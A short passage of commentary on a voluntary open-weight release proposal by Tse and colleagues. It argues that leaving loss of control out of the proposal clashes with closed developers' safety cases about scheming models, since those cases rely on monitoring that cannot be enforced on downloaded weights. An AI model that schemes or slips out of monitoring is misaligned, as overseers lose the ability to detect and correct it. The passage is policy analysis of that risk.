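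The zones and thresholds that Tse and colleagues propose are voluntary, although Z.ai helped write them. The proposal leaves out loss of control because its authors see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. This is hard to reconcile with closed developers' current safety arguments about scheming, which increasingly rely on monitoring that nobody can enforce on a downloaded model.
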